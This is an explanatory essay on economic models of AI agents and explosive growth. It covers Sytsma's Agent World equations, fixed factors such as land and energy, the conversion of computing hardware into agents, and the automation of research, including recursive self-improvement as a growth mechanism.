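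In *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about how far to trust such models. Besiroglu estimated a 65 percent chance that, once AI can do most human work, the economy will grow at ten times its past rate for at least a decade. Clancy, an economist, put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. He accepted that the models imply explosive growth if AI can do everything, but doubted that they remain reliable so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. The models' results are sensitive to saving rates and computer prices, which supports some of that caution even for someone who accepts the equations.

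### What the Agent World equation implies for wages

Sytsma does not report wages or address the distribution of income, but the production function implies a wage if employers pay people what they add to output. An agent then earns its owner ω times a person's wage. According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), when AI and people are perfect substitutes, adding AI capital while holding other capital fixed lowers both the wage and the rental price of the AI.

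Over time, other capital grows to match. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. In Agent World with fixed technology and prices, wages stay constant in the long run while output grows by 5 or 10 percent a year, so the share of output that people earn by working shrinks towards zero.

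How faster growth affects wages depends on what causes it. If better general technology raises growth from 5 to 10 percent, wages end up 25 percent higher, because the technology makes people more productive too. If cheaper hardware causes the same rise in growth, wages end up 20 percent lower, because people are competing with cheaper agents.

### Land, energy and other fixed factors

Investment can produce more chips, and more factories to make them, but it cannot produce more land or sunlight. Economists call an input in fixed supply a fixed factor. Sytsma describes one as part of Korinek and Suh's model, but it appears only in an extension, where it stands for minerals or matter. In that extension, output after full automation is

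Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1−α)

where M is the fixed factor and α is now the weight on capital and labour together. Korinek and Suh give M a weight of 10 percent and keep technology constant. Each new machine has less of M to work with, so returns diminish and growth eventually stops, as in Solow's model but with minerals in the place of workers. In their simulation, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years people have lost their scarcity value, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do.

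Trammell and Korinek use a similar equation but let technology improve, and growth then continues at a steady rate. If the fixed factor has a weight of 5 percent and capital grows as fast as output, the growth rate must satisfy g = g_A + 0.95g, so

g = g_A / 0.05

Technology growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent. A fixed factor therefore keeps growth from accelerating when technology improves steadily, but growth can still be very fast if the factor's weight is small enough. Hanson's diminishing returns have the same effect on growth as a fixed factor with a weight of 23 percent.

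If technology in this version helps people and machines equally, wages stagnate in the long run. If it helps only machines and machines are perfect substitutes for people, Trammell and Korinek find that wages fall towards zero.

Even without better technology, a fixed factor can take a long time to slow growth. If Agent World starts with 10 percent growth and a fixed factor with a weight of 5 percent, growth would still be nearly 8 percent after output had risen tenfold and nearly 6 percent after it had risen a hundredfold. With a weight of 10 percent, growth would be about 5.5 percent after the tenfold rise and 2 percent after the hundredfold rise.

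The lower weight is closer to current evidence. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not rising appreciably. Erdil and Besiroglu look at physical quantities. They report that about a thousand times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and that buildings and cities cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if resource use rose in proportion. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take just under 18 years. They also calculate that if AI automated research as well, growth could accelerate even with a fixed-factor weight of up to 32 percent.

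These calculations mostly assume that the fixed factor's weight stays constant as the economy grows. If its elasticity of substitution with other inputs is below one, its share of income rises as the number of machines grows, and output approaches a ceiling unless people find better ways to use the factor. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of this elasticity for energy that are often far below one over short periods but much higher over longer ones, as firms find ways to use less energy. Energy shortages could therefore hold back a sudden boom in agents much more than the same expansion spread over several decades.

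## From computing hardware to a population of agents

The number of agents in Agent World depends on how much computing hardware the economy owns and how many agents each unit of it can run:

L_AI = χ K_c

K_c is compute capital, the stock of hardware on which AI runs. χ (chi) is the conversion rate, the number of full-time-equivalent agents that one unit of compute capital supports. In Sytsma's simulations, χ predicts the growth gap better than any other parameter, but it is among the hardest to estimate.

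### From output to hardware

Compute capital changes over time according to

dK_c/dt = s_c Y / P_c − δ_c K_c

As before, s_c is the share of output spent on hardware, P_c is its price and δ_c is its depreciation rate. Sytsma varies s_c from 0.3 to 10 percent and assumes that the price falls 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor of 1 percent of its 2025 level. The price is still at 3.9 percent of that level in 2045 and would not reach the floor until 2053, so the floor has no effect on the simulations.

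Suppose an economy has an output of $30 trillion, growing by 2 percent a year, and spends 1 percent of it on AI hardware. An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs about $30,000, according to *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI that is built around computing power. In the first year, the economy can buy 10 million H100s. Because spending rises by 2 percent a year and the price falls by 15 percent a year, purchases then grow by 20 percent a year. If the economy starts with no AI hardware and loses 15 percent of its stock each year, it owns the equivalent of 1.3 billion H100s in 2045. If prices stayed constant, it would own 87 million.

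Most of this growth therefore comes from cheaper hardware. If hardware prices stayed constant, output would have to grow by 20 percent a year for purchases to rise as fast.

Depreciation matters less. Doubling the rate in this example to about 30 percent a year, the estimate Epoch AI uses for computing hardware, would lower the 2045 stock by only 30 percent. The effect is limited because purchases grow so quickly that half of the stock is from the latest two years.

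The 15 percent fall in prices is on the cautious side. Sytsma cites a 2022 Epoch AI study which found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, a price fall of 24 percent a year. At that rate the price would reach the floor in 2041. An older estimate by the research group AI Impacts, also in Sytsma's appendix, implies a fall of 13 to 21 percent a year.

The accounting also has a small inconsistency. Sytsma describes the saving rate, s, as covering all capital, but the equations put all of s into ordinary capital and then add s_c. An economy with s at 25 percent and s_c at 10 percent therefore invests 35 percent of its output.

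### The takeoff year

Sytsma adds a feature called AI self-replication. In a takeoff year, which varies between 2026 and 2030, χ starts to depend on the price of hardware:

χ(t) = χ₀ × (P_c(2025) / P_c(t))^η

χ₀ is the starting value. The elasticity η (eta) sets how strongly χ responds to the price, and it ranges from 0.1 to 1. The table shows what happens by 2045, using the same example economy for the last column.

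| η | χ in 2045, relative to 2025 | Agents per dollar of new hardware, relative to 2025 | Eventual growth in the number of agents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 1 | 26 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 36 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 131 | 30% |
| 1 | 26 | 670 | 41% |

In this model, when hardware gets cheaper, a dollar buys more units and each unit supports more agents. When η is 1, the number of agents per dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the hardware price.

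"Self-replication" is a misleading name for this. The price depends only on the calendar year, and χ depends only on the price, so χ would rise just as much in an economy with no agents. Agents can add to their own numbers only by raising output, part of which goes to hardware. If agents greatly outnumber people, and ordinary capital and technology are fixed, doubling the number of agents raises both output and hardware purchases by 57 percent. This feedback would exist without η or a takeoff year.

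The takeoff year has little effect on χ in 2045. The formula compares the current price with the price in 2025, so at takeoff χ reflects all the price falls since 2025. If η is 1 and takeoff comes in 2030, χ more than doubles immediately, and from then on it is the same as if takeoff had come in 2026. An economy with a late takeoff has fewer agents for up to four years and loses whatever growth the missing agents would have produced.

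Sytsma's description of η also differs from the formula. Sytsma writes that an η of 1 could double the number of agents for each tenfold fall in price. In the formula, an η of 1 raises χ tenfold, and a doubling would require an η of 0.3.

### How much computing an agent needs

Sytsma measures computation in petaFLOP-days to choose a range for χ. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a petaFLOP-day is the work done in a day by a processor that performs 10^15 of them per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100.

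Sytsma equates the human brain with 10^15 operations per second. A full-time job in the US government averages 5.7 hours per calendar day, so a brain-level agent needs 5.7/24, or 0.24, petaFLOP-days for a day's work. But Sytsma then uses values of χ from 0.00001 to 0.01, which imply 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days per agent. Even the lower figure is about 420 times the 0.24 petaFLOP-days based on the brain.

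The units might explain the difference. A petaFLOP-day is an amount of computation, much as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy, whereas compute capital is a stock of machines. Converting between them requires knowing how long a machine takes to deliver the computation, which Sytsma does not specify. The table compares three possible readings, using the H100's price of $30,000. Under all three, the hardware for a brain-level agent costs about $7,100.

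| One unit of compute capital is | χ for a brain-level agent | Hardware cost per agent if χ is 0.01 | Hardware cost per agent if χ is 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a processor that delivers one petaFLOP-day a day | 4.2 | $3 million | $3 billion |
| enough hardware to deliver one petaFLOP-day a year | 0.012 | $8,200 | $8.2 million |
| one dollar's worth of 2025 hardware | 0.00014 | $100 | $100,000 |

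If the period is a day, even the cheapest agent costs almost four times $790,000, the cost at which a machine worker would break even according to Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. An agent that does the work of ten people could still pay for itself. If the period is a year, the brain benchmark is close to the top of the range, since 0.24 petaFLOP-days a day comes to 87 a year. The lowest value then describes agents that need over a thousand times as much computation as a brain.

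The third reading arises because Sytsma sets the 2025 price of a unit to 1. If output is in dollars, a unit is a dollar's worth of hardware, and the brain benchmark falls near the middle of the range. But Sytsma's parameter table gives the unit as a petaFLOP-day. The report states neither the units of output nor the starting stock of hardware, so one cannot tell which reading the simulations follow.

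Another possible explanation is that χ covers more than an agent's technical needs. Sytsma writes that it also reflects how the market divides computing between agents and other uses, and that the parameters already account for practical limits such as energy. This could justify a value somewhat below the brain benchmark, but on the first reading it would mean that at most 0.24 percent of the hardware runs agents.

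The ambiguity directly affects the growth results because growth depends on the number of agents per dollar, χ/P_c. For a given χ, this ratio differs by a factor of up to 30,000 across the three readings.

### Separating training from use

Agents in Agent World need no training. In practice, a developer has to train a model before anyone can use it, and hardware can't run agents while it is being used for training. In GATE, Epoch AI treats training and running models (inference) as competing uses of the same hardware. A model has to be trained only once, just as Romer's disk drive has to be designed only once, but every running copy needs its own computing power.

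The amount of training determines which tasks AI can do. Suppose, for illustration, that AI starts to take over new tasks once developers train a model with more than 10^30 operations, and that it can do every task at 10^34. In GATE's formula, each tenfold increase in training adds the same share of tasks, so 10^31 operations would automate a quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at 10^30, and 10^32 would automate half of them. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing available for it divided by the amount one worker needs. This plays the role of χ, but harder tasks require more computing per worker.

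Within limits, a model can make up for less training by using more computation when it runs. In an example from Epoch AI, a model trained with 10^30 operations can do tasks that would otherwise require one trained with 10^31, if it uses 100 times as much computation for each task. Each digital worker on the hardest of those tasks then needs 100 times as much computation to run. Agents might therefore be able to do a job long before the economy has enough hardware to run many of them. Sytsma's model leaves out this stage because it applies a single χ to all work.

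In Epoch AI's model, progress in hardware and software also depends on research spending. Better software lets every existing chip support more agents, whereas better chip designs help only when someone buys the new chips. In Sytsma's formula, a fall in the price of new hardware raises χ for the whole stock, including chips that are years old. That assumption makes more sense if η stands for software improvements that coincide with falling hardware prices.

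A third difference is the cost of expanding quickly. In Sytsma's model, an economy can put 10 percent of its output into hardware without raising the price. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the cost per chip rises with the speed of expansion, partly because a semiconductor plant takes about two years to build. With illustrative values in GATE's formula (an exponent of 3 and a scale parameter of 1), expanding the world's stock of chips by 10 percent in a year raises the cost per chip to 10 percent above normal, and doubling the stock in a year raises it to 2.3 times normal.

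GATE describes the path from hardware to agents more realistically, but it replaces one uncertain number with several. One of them is the amount of training that full automation would take, which is unknown and no easier to measure than χ.

### Current spending and the hardware it buys

Sytsma bases the lower limit for s_c on worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services, which ran at about $360 billion a year at the end of 2024, or 0.36 percent of world output. This is a rough proxy because the spending also covers staff and electricity, and much of the computing is not for AI.

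AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Each $300 billion is about 0.3 percent of world output but 1 percent of US output. The difference matters because Sytsma calibrates the model to the United States but uses this investment's share of world output.

Spending is also rising much faster than output. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to the same page. That is somewhat faster than the 2.25-fold annual growth that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025, although the two use slightly different measures.

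If hardware prices fall by 15 to 24 percent a year, sustaining 2.6-fold growth would require spending to roughly double every year. Spending would rise from 0.36 percent of world output to more than Sytsma's upper limit of 10 percent within five years. The present boom therefore has to slow fairly soon, but it could first raise s_c well above its starting value. The simulations cannot reproduce such a rise because s_c is constant in each one.

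Li and Bye estimate how many agents this hardware could run. High-bandwidth memory currently limits chip production, so they use its projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips could be made. Running the most capable current models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could supply as many as 8 billion full-time employees. The choice of model alone changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57, so a wide range for χ is reasonable.

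These figures can be used to check the cost of an agent. For every trillion dollars of hardware cost, the estimate for top models is $1,400 to $7,100 per full-time equivalent, no more than the brain benchmark.

Measurements on individual chips also support the lower costs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own figures of 1.4 coding agents at a time on an H200 and 57.5 on a GB300. The H200, which has about the same peak speed as the H100, would supply the hours of about six full-time workers if its agents ran around the clock. The brain benchmark implies 4.2 workers, and the first reading of Sytsma's units allows at most 0.01.

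However, an hour of an agent's work may not be equivalent to an hour of a person's. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The number of running agents is therefore weak evidence of ω, the number of people whose work one agent can do. Sytsma sets ω to at least 1.

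There may also not be enough work for all these agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20 percent of the computing served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would therefore have to fall, or some of the hardware would stand idle. In Agent World, every agent has a job, and investment stays at the same share of output regardless of its return.

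### The falling cost of a given capability

The evidence on η comes from how quickly AI gets cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science test, on which a score of 75 percent cost 30 cents per question in January 2025.

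In Sytsma's model, the cost of an agent falls by at most 28 percent a year, when η is 1. A 13-fold annual fall would require an η of about 15 and would reduce the cost as much in two and a half years as Sytsma's most optimistic case does in twenty.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between AI companies, and the paper attributes about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms. If χ rose threefold a year, it would grow as much in three years as the formula allows in twenty with η at 1.

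A more direct measure gives a smaller η. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as many agents. With prices falling by 15 percent a year, η is 3.5. The estimate uses the memory and communication speeds of newer chips, so it reflects better hardware rather than better software.

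All these estimates suggest that Sytsma's range for η is too low for the next few years, but they don't show that agents able to replace people will get cheaper at the same rate. A fixed test score becomes easy to reach once developers can train small models to match it, while the best models may use more computation for each task. The trend also can't last for two decades, since a threefold improvement every year would multiply χ by 3.5 billion by 2045.

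Prices for the best models could rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage of computing will make frontier models more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models. It also predicts that these smaller models will quickly catch up with today's frontier. Sytsma's smooth price decline might then be roughly right for established capabilities but temporarily wrong for the newest agents.

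### Electricity

Sytsma's model accounts for the hardware that agents need but does not explicitly include energy. Sytsma cites a 2025 forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. Sytsma also acknowledges that electricity generation, cooling and chip manufacturing could limit the number of agents.

According to Nvidia figures reported by Wccftech, one megawatt can run 2,600 simultaneous agents on the older H200 chip and 61,400 on the newer GB300. If those rates held for entire data centres, a tenth of the forecast power could run about 85 million agents on the H200 or 2 billion on the GB300. The per-megawatt figures come from the company that sells the chips, and more demanding models would use more electricity per agent.

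Electricity becomes a serious constraint in the more extreme simulations, where there are thousands of agents for every human worker. In an economy with 165 million workers, a thousand full-time-equivalent agents per worker would need about 640 gigawatts at the GB300's efficiency, about twice the forecast for all the world's AI data centres in 2030. Chips would probably be more efficient by 2045, but nothing in the model makes efficiency keep pace with the number of agents.

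Electricity costs would also matter more as hardware became cheaper. If a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip for a year costs about $700, which is 2 percent of an H100's price today. Sytsma's assumptions imply that the price of the same computing power would fall to $1,160 by 2045. A year of electricity would then cost 60 percent as much as the hardware, unless chips also become more efficient.

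The physical limit is much higher. Epoch AI caps computing at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, the amount that highly efficient chips could perform with 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. This would be enough to run about 27 quadrillion brain-level agents, or more than three million for every person alive.

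## AI agents as researchers

In Agent World, agents can also do research. Sytsma adds them to the human researchers:

R = L_R + ψ_agent × L_R,AI

L_R is the number of human researchers, as in Tool World, and L_R,AI is the number of agents doing research. ψ_agent is the number of human researchers whose work one agent can do, and corresponds to ω in production. Research here could continue without people, whereas in Tool World it would stop.

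The main text of the RAND report gives ψ_agent a range of 1 to 10, but the parameter table and appendix give 1 to 20. Sytsma justifies the upper limit of 20 by assuming that an agent works a little over four times as much as a person and is four times as productive. The reasoning is that research needs less contact with the physical world than production does, which is truer of mathematics than of chemistry.

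Adding agents to research closes the loop that Davidson describes: output buys hardware, hardware runs agents, and the agents' ideas raise output.

### How many agents do research

Sytsma's equations do not specify how agents are divided between research and production. The production function uses L_AI, which is every agent the hardware can run. The research equation uses L_R,AI, for which there is no equation. Sytsma assumes in a footnote that computing power flows to its most valuable uses, but this does not give a rule for dividing the agents. If the simulations include every agent in both equations, they count each agent's full-time labour twice. The model also counts human researchers twice, but they are only 0.5 percent of the labour force, so this hardly affects the results.

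The share of agents doing research can greatly change growth. If 0.5 percent of an economy's 165 million workers are researchers, it has 825,000 human researchers. If agents do ten times as much research as these humans, total research effort is 11 times as high, and with β at 1, technology growth rises from 0.9 to 9.9 percent a year. With a ψ_agent of 10, this takes only 825,000 agents. Li and Bye's lowest estimate was that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run 140 million agents, so less than 1 percent of that capacity would be enough.

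If agents instead divide their work as people do, with 0.5 percent of them in research, the same jump would take 165 million agents. Agents would make up 90 percent of all researchers only once the economy had nine agents for every human worker.

### Two conditions for explosive growth

Any constant split changes when growth accelerates but not whether it does. That depends on the exponents, and on whether agents also produce goods.

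Suppose first that agents do all the research but only people can produce goods, and that population and hardware prices are constant. In the long run, ordinary capital grows in line with output, so output is proportional to technology, A. Spending on hardware is a fixed share of output, so the number of research agents is also proportional to A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

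dA/dt ∝ A^β × A^φ = A^(β+φ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g_A ∝ A^(β+φ−1)

If β + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as technology advances, and growth explodes. If the sum is 1, growth is steady, and if it is less than 1, growth slows.

Tracing the feedback loop once gives the same result. A 1 percent rise in technology eventually raises output, hardware and the number of research agents by 1 percent each. The extra research then raises technology by a further β/(1−φ) percent. With Sytsma's values of 1 for β and 0.45 for φ, this further rise is 1.8 percent, so each round adds more than the one before. If φ were −2, it would be 0.33 percent, and the increases would shrink toward zero.

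If agents also produce goods, an economy can grow by buying more of them even if technology stands still, provided they are cheap and productive enough. The number of research agents then grows exponentially, which sustains exponential growth in technology when φ is below 1. But better technology also makes each agent produce more, so the economy can buy hardware faster and research effort grows faster too. Growth therefore cannot settle at a constant rate, and it explodes for any φ below 1, as long as β is above zero.

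| φ, with β at 1 | Further rise in technology after a 1% rise, if agents only do research | Growth if agents only do research | Growth if agents do research and produce goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8% | explodes | explodes |
| 0 | 1% | steady | explodes |
| −2 | 0.33% | slows | explodes |

In the last column, the explosion requires much more hardware when φ is low. Once agents do nearly all the work, technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(1−α), whatever φ is. But each doubling of technology takes about 2.3 times as much hardware as before if φ is 0.45, and nearly 13 times as much if φ is −2.

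Agents may also start out too expensive for their numbers to grow by investment alone. In the earlier example, growth without better technology was possible only if X, the effective labour that a unit of output buys each year, was at least 0.063. If X started at 0.04, technology would first need to improve by 58 percent, or hardware prices to fall by 37 percent.

Even where growth explodes, it can take a long time. With agents only in research and Sytsma's values, technology has to rise 4.7-fold before its growth rate doubles. If technology initially grows 2 percent a year, this takes about 56 years, and the formula gives infinite growth after 111. If it initially grows 10 percent a year, the growth rate doubles after 11 years and becomes infinite after 22. These figures assume that capital keeps up with output, which becomes less realistic as growth accelerates. For a simulation that ends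 in 2045, the size of the initial jump in research effort therefore matters at least as much as whether the condition for explosive growth is met.

Some estimates of φ are below zero, which do not meet the first condition if β is at most 1. In that case, the outcome depends on whether agents can also produce goods.

### Partial and full automation of research

These conditions agree with those of Aghion and colleagues, who distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at any given date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so in practice the second kind means growth that speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

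Automating only the production of goods gives the first kind. Output is then A × K, and if technology improves at a constant rate g, output grows at g + sA − δ, which keeps rising with A. Automating only research can give the second kind. In this example, output is technology times a fixed number of workers, and research depends on capital:

dA/dt = K A^φ

Capital has an exponent of 1, so β is 1 and growth explodes when φ is greater than zero, as the first condition requires.

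In a third example, growth can explode without full automation. Aghion and colleagues treat the exponent on capital in each equation as the share of tasks that machines do. In the report's notation, with technology that raises the output of labour, growth explodes if the automated share of research plus φ exceeds 1. With φ at 0.45, machines would have to do just over 55 percent of research tasks. This result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task has to be automated for growth to explode.

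The original proof of this third result contained a mistake, but the result still holds. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Jones credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, and links to another proof, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Research that AI never fully automates can still produce fast growth if automation keeps advancing. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, and the number of people per remaining task grows exponentially. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year has the same long-run effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2 percent a year. With φ at 0.45 and a constant number of researchers, technology would then grow by 3.6 percent a year.

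In the fourth example, an AI improves itself, and its cognitive ability can become unlimited in finite time. Output doesn't necessarily become unlimited too, because production also requires physical tasks. That happens only if the AI can also greatly speed up the discovery of better physical technology. Aghion and colleagues regard this as an open question, since natural laws limit some processes regardless of how intelligent the researcher is.

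They also object that AI could weaken firms' incentive to innovate. Suppose every innovation has one step that machines can do and another that needs people. As machines speed up the first step, each innovation displaces the last one sooner, so a firm has less time to profit from it. In the extreme case, with no time between innovations, the return on human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. The objection is weaker if agents can do both steps, or if governments pay for research that firms no longer find profitable.

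### Feedback between software, hardware and the wider economy

The loop in Agent World has only one kind of technology. In practice, research on software makes AI more efficient, research on chips makes its hardware cheaper, and research elsewhere makes the economy richer. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these fields as a network in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

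In a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years.

A simplified calculation helps to explain why 5 percent can matter so much. It isn't the paper's own formula, but it follows the same logic. Let r be the percentage by which a field's technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent, and let f be the share of that field's research that AI does, again in Cobb-Douglas form. The total amount of AI research depends on the efficiency of the software, the amount of computing that a dollar buys, and the number of dollars. A 1 percent improvement in any of these raises AI research effort by 1 percent in every field. Growth therefore explodes if

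f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + f₃r₃ > 1

where the three terms are for software, hardware and general technology. With only general technology and full automation, this is the earlier condition, since r is β/(1−φ).

If r is 0.83 for software, fully automating software research would not by itself reach the threshold of 1, above which growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek's estimate for semiconductors puts r for hardware at about 5, so automating 5 percent of hardware research would add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.08. If r for hardware is only 2, the total is 0.93. Automating 5 percent of general research as well, with Sytsma's ratio of 1.8, would add another 0.09 and bring the total to 1.02.

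The outcome in such cases depends on small differences between numbers that economists have barely measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition with economic feedback as future work.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The speed of automation is therefore a central quantity, alongside the returns to research.

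### Doing research more cheaply and doing more kinds of it

Halving the cost of an AI agent has a different effect on AI progress from doubling the number of kinds of task it can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models these two improvements separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power delivers on those tasks. Tadepalli examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of hardware and a fixed number of human researchers.

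Tadepalli finds that AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes very cheap to use for some tasks, but people remain slow at the rest, which limits overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same hardware has to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power.

The test for each is its rate of return on research. For efficiency, this is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the return is greater than one, each round of research raises efficiency by more than enough to support the next. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

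Nobody can observe the share of research tasks that AI can do, so Tadepalli infers capability from the length of tasks that models complete. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do. About 46 percent of the growth in task length comes from better software, and the rest comes from more computing power. The resulting return is 3.45, which measures how fast the limit that human tasks place on research rises.

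Both estimated returns are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both exceed one in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only span the published evidence. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of simulations. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by an order of magnitude, and learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

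The capability estimate may be too favourable. It assumes that an AI system can do every task below a certain length, so short tasks that require good judgment count as automated along with routine coding. The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could hold back AI research however many agents are available. However, it also omits the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing what to investigate.

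An efficiency return slightly below one would still allow very fast progress in an economy that keeps buying hardware. If capability is not the constraint and the efficiency return is r, efficiency eventually grows r/(1−r) times as fast as the hardware stock. At a return of 0.5 the two grow equally fast, and at 0.9 efficiency grows nine times as fast. Growth would not be explosive in the strict sense, but over 20 years it might be hard to distinguish from explosive growth.

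In Agent World, every agent can do every research task, so capability is complete from the start. Efficiency corresponds to the combination of χ, the number of agents per unit of hardware, and ψ_agent, the research each agent does. Tadepalli objects to measuring researchers on one such scale because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same objection applies to ψ_agent, because adding more agents will not help if there is some part of research that agents cannot do.

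### What agents have achieved in research

Agents have done best on problems where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a system of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the agents worked largely autonomously for 88 hours, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. TechSpot reports that the system produced a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

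If all the agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, or about 420 full-time years. ψ_agent would be 1 if mathematicians would have needed 420 years of combined work to find the same proof, and 20 if they would have needed 8,400. Nobody knows the right figure, and possibly no number of additional mathematicians would have found the proof soon. People also dispute whether the system benefited from unpublished work by two mathematicians, who would then deserve some of the credit.

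OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Each million dollars of that total works out to about $2,400 per full-time year of agent work. If the total was $5 million, ten agents would cost about $120,000 a year, so agents could be worth using in research even if it took ten of them to match one person. Sytsma's range for ψ_agent starts at 1, so it excludes that case.

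Computer code offers a similar advantage, because a program's speed is easy to measure. Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved code used in AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The new version performed more than 15 percent better than the best human versions. Expert engineers judged its strategy similar to that of the best human versions but better executed. By contrast, in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, some of the deeper advances came from people, including a new training method that cut the time by 21 percent.

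That contest also has a measurable goal, but its results are harder to check. A computer can check a proof easily, whereas testing a training method requires training a model, so agents can try far fewer ideas. Partial success would also be hard to express as a ψ_agent. If an agent found a method with a tenth of the gain of the best human method, its ψ_agent would not be 0.1, because ten such agents might all find the same minor improvement.

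The evidence is thinner and less favourable where people have to judge the result. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, but for these projects ψ_agent was close to zero if one counts finished research. The engineering could still have saved a human researcher a lot of time, so the same system would have been useful as an assistive tool.

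These results suggest that ψ_agent is already above 1, possibly far above, for some problems whose solutions are easy to check automatically, and well below 1 for open-ended research. It may rise quickly for both, but Sytsma holds it constant in each simulation. He also uses a single value for all research, and averaging across the two kinds can greatly overstate what agents add. Suppose that half of all research is easy to check, and that agents have a ψ_agent of 20 there and zero elsewhere. With as many agents as human researchers, the average of 10 makes research effort 11 times as high. But if every discovery needs equal amounts of both kinds of work, the best people can do is leave the checkable half to the agents and move to the other half, which only doubles the number of discoveries.

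## How quickly new ideas become harder to find

In the earlier example, agents initially made technology grow 11 times as fast. How quickly that growth rate falls back depends on the knowledge exponent, φ.

### Measuring research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers producing it. For the whole US economy, they measured technology by total factor productivity. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property, such as research and software, by the average wage of men with a university degree. Dividing by a wage removes increases in spending that only reflect higher pay.

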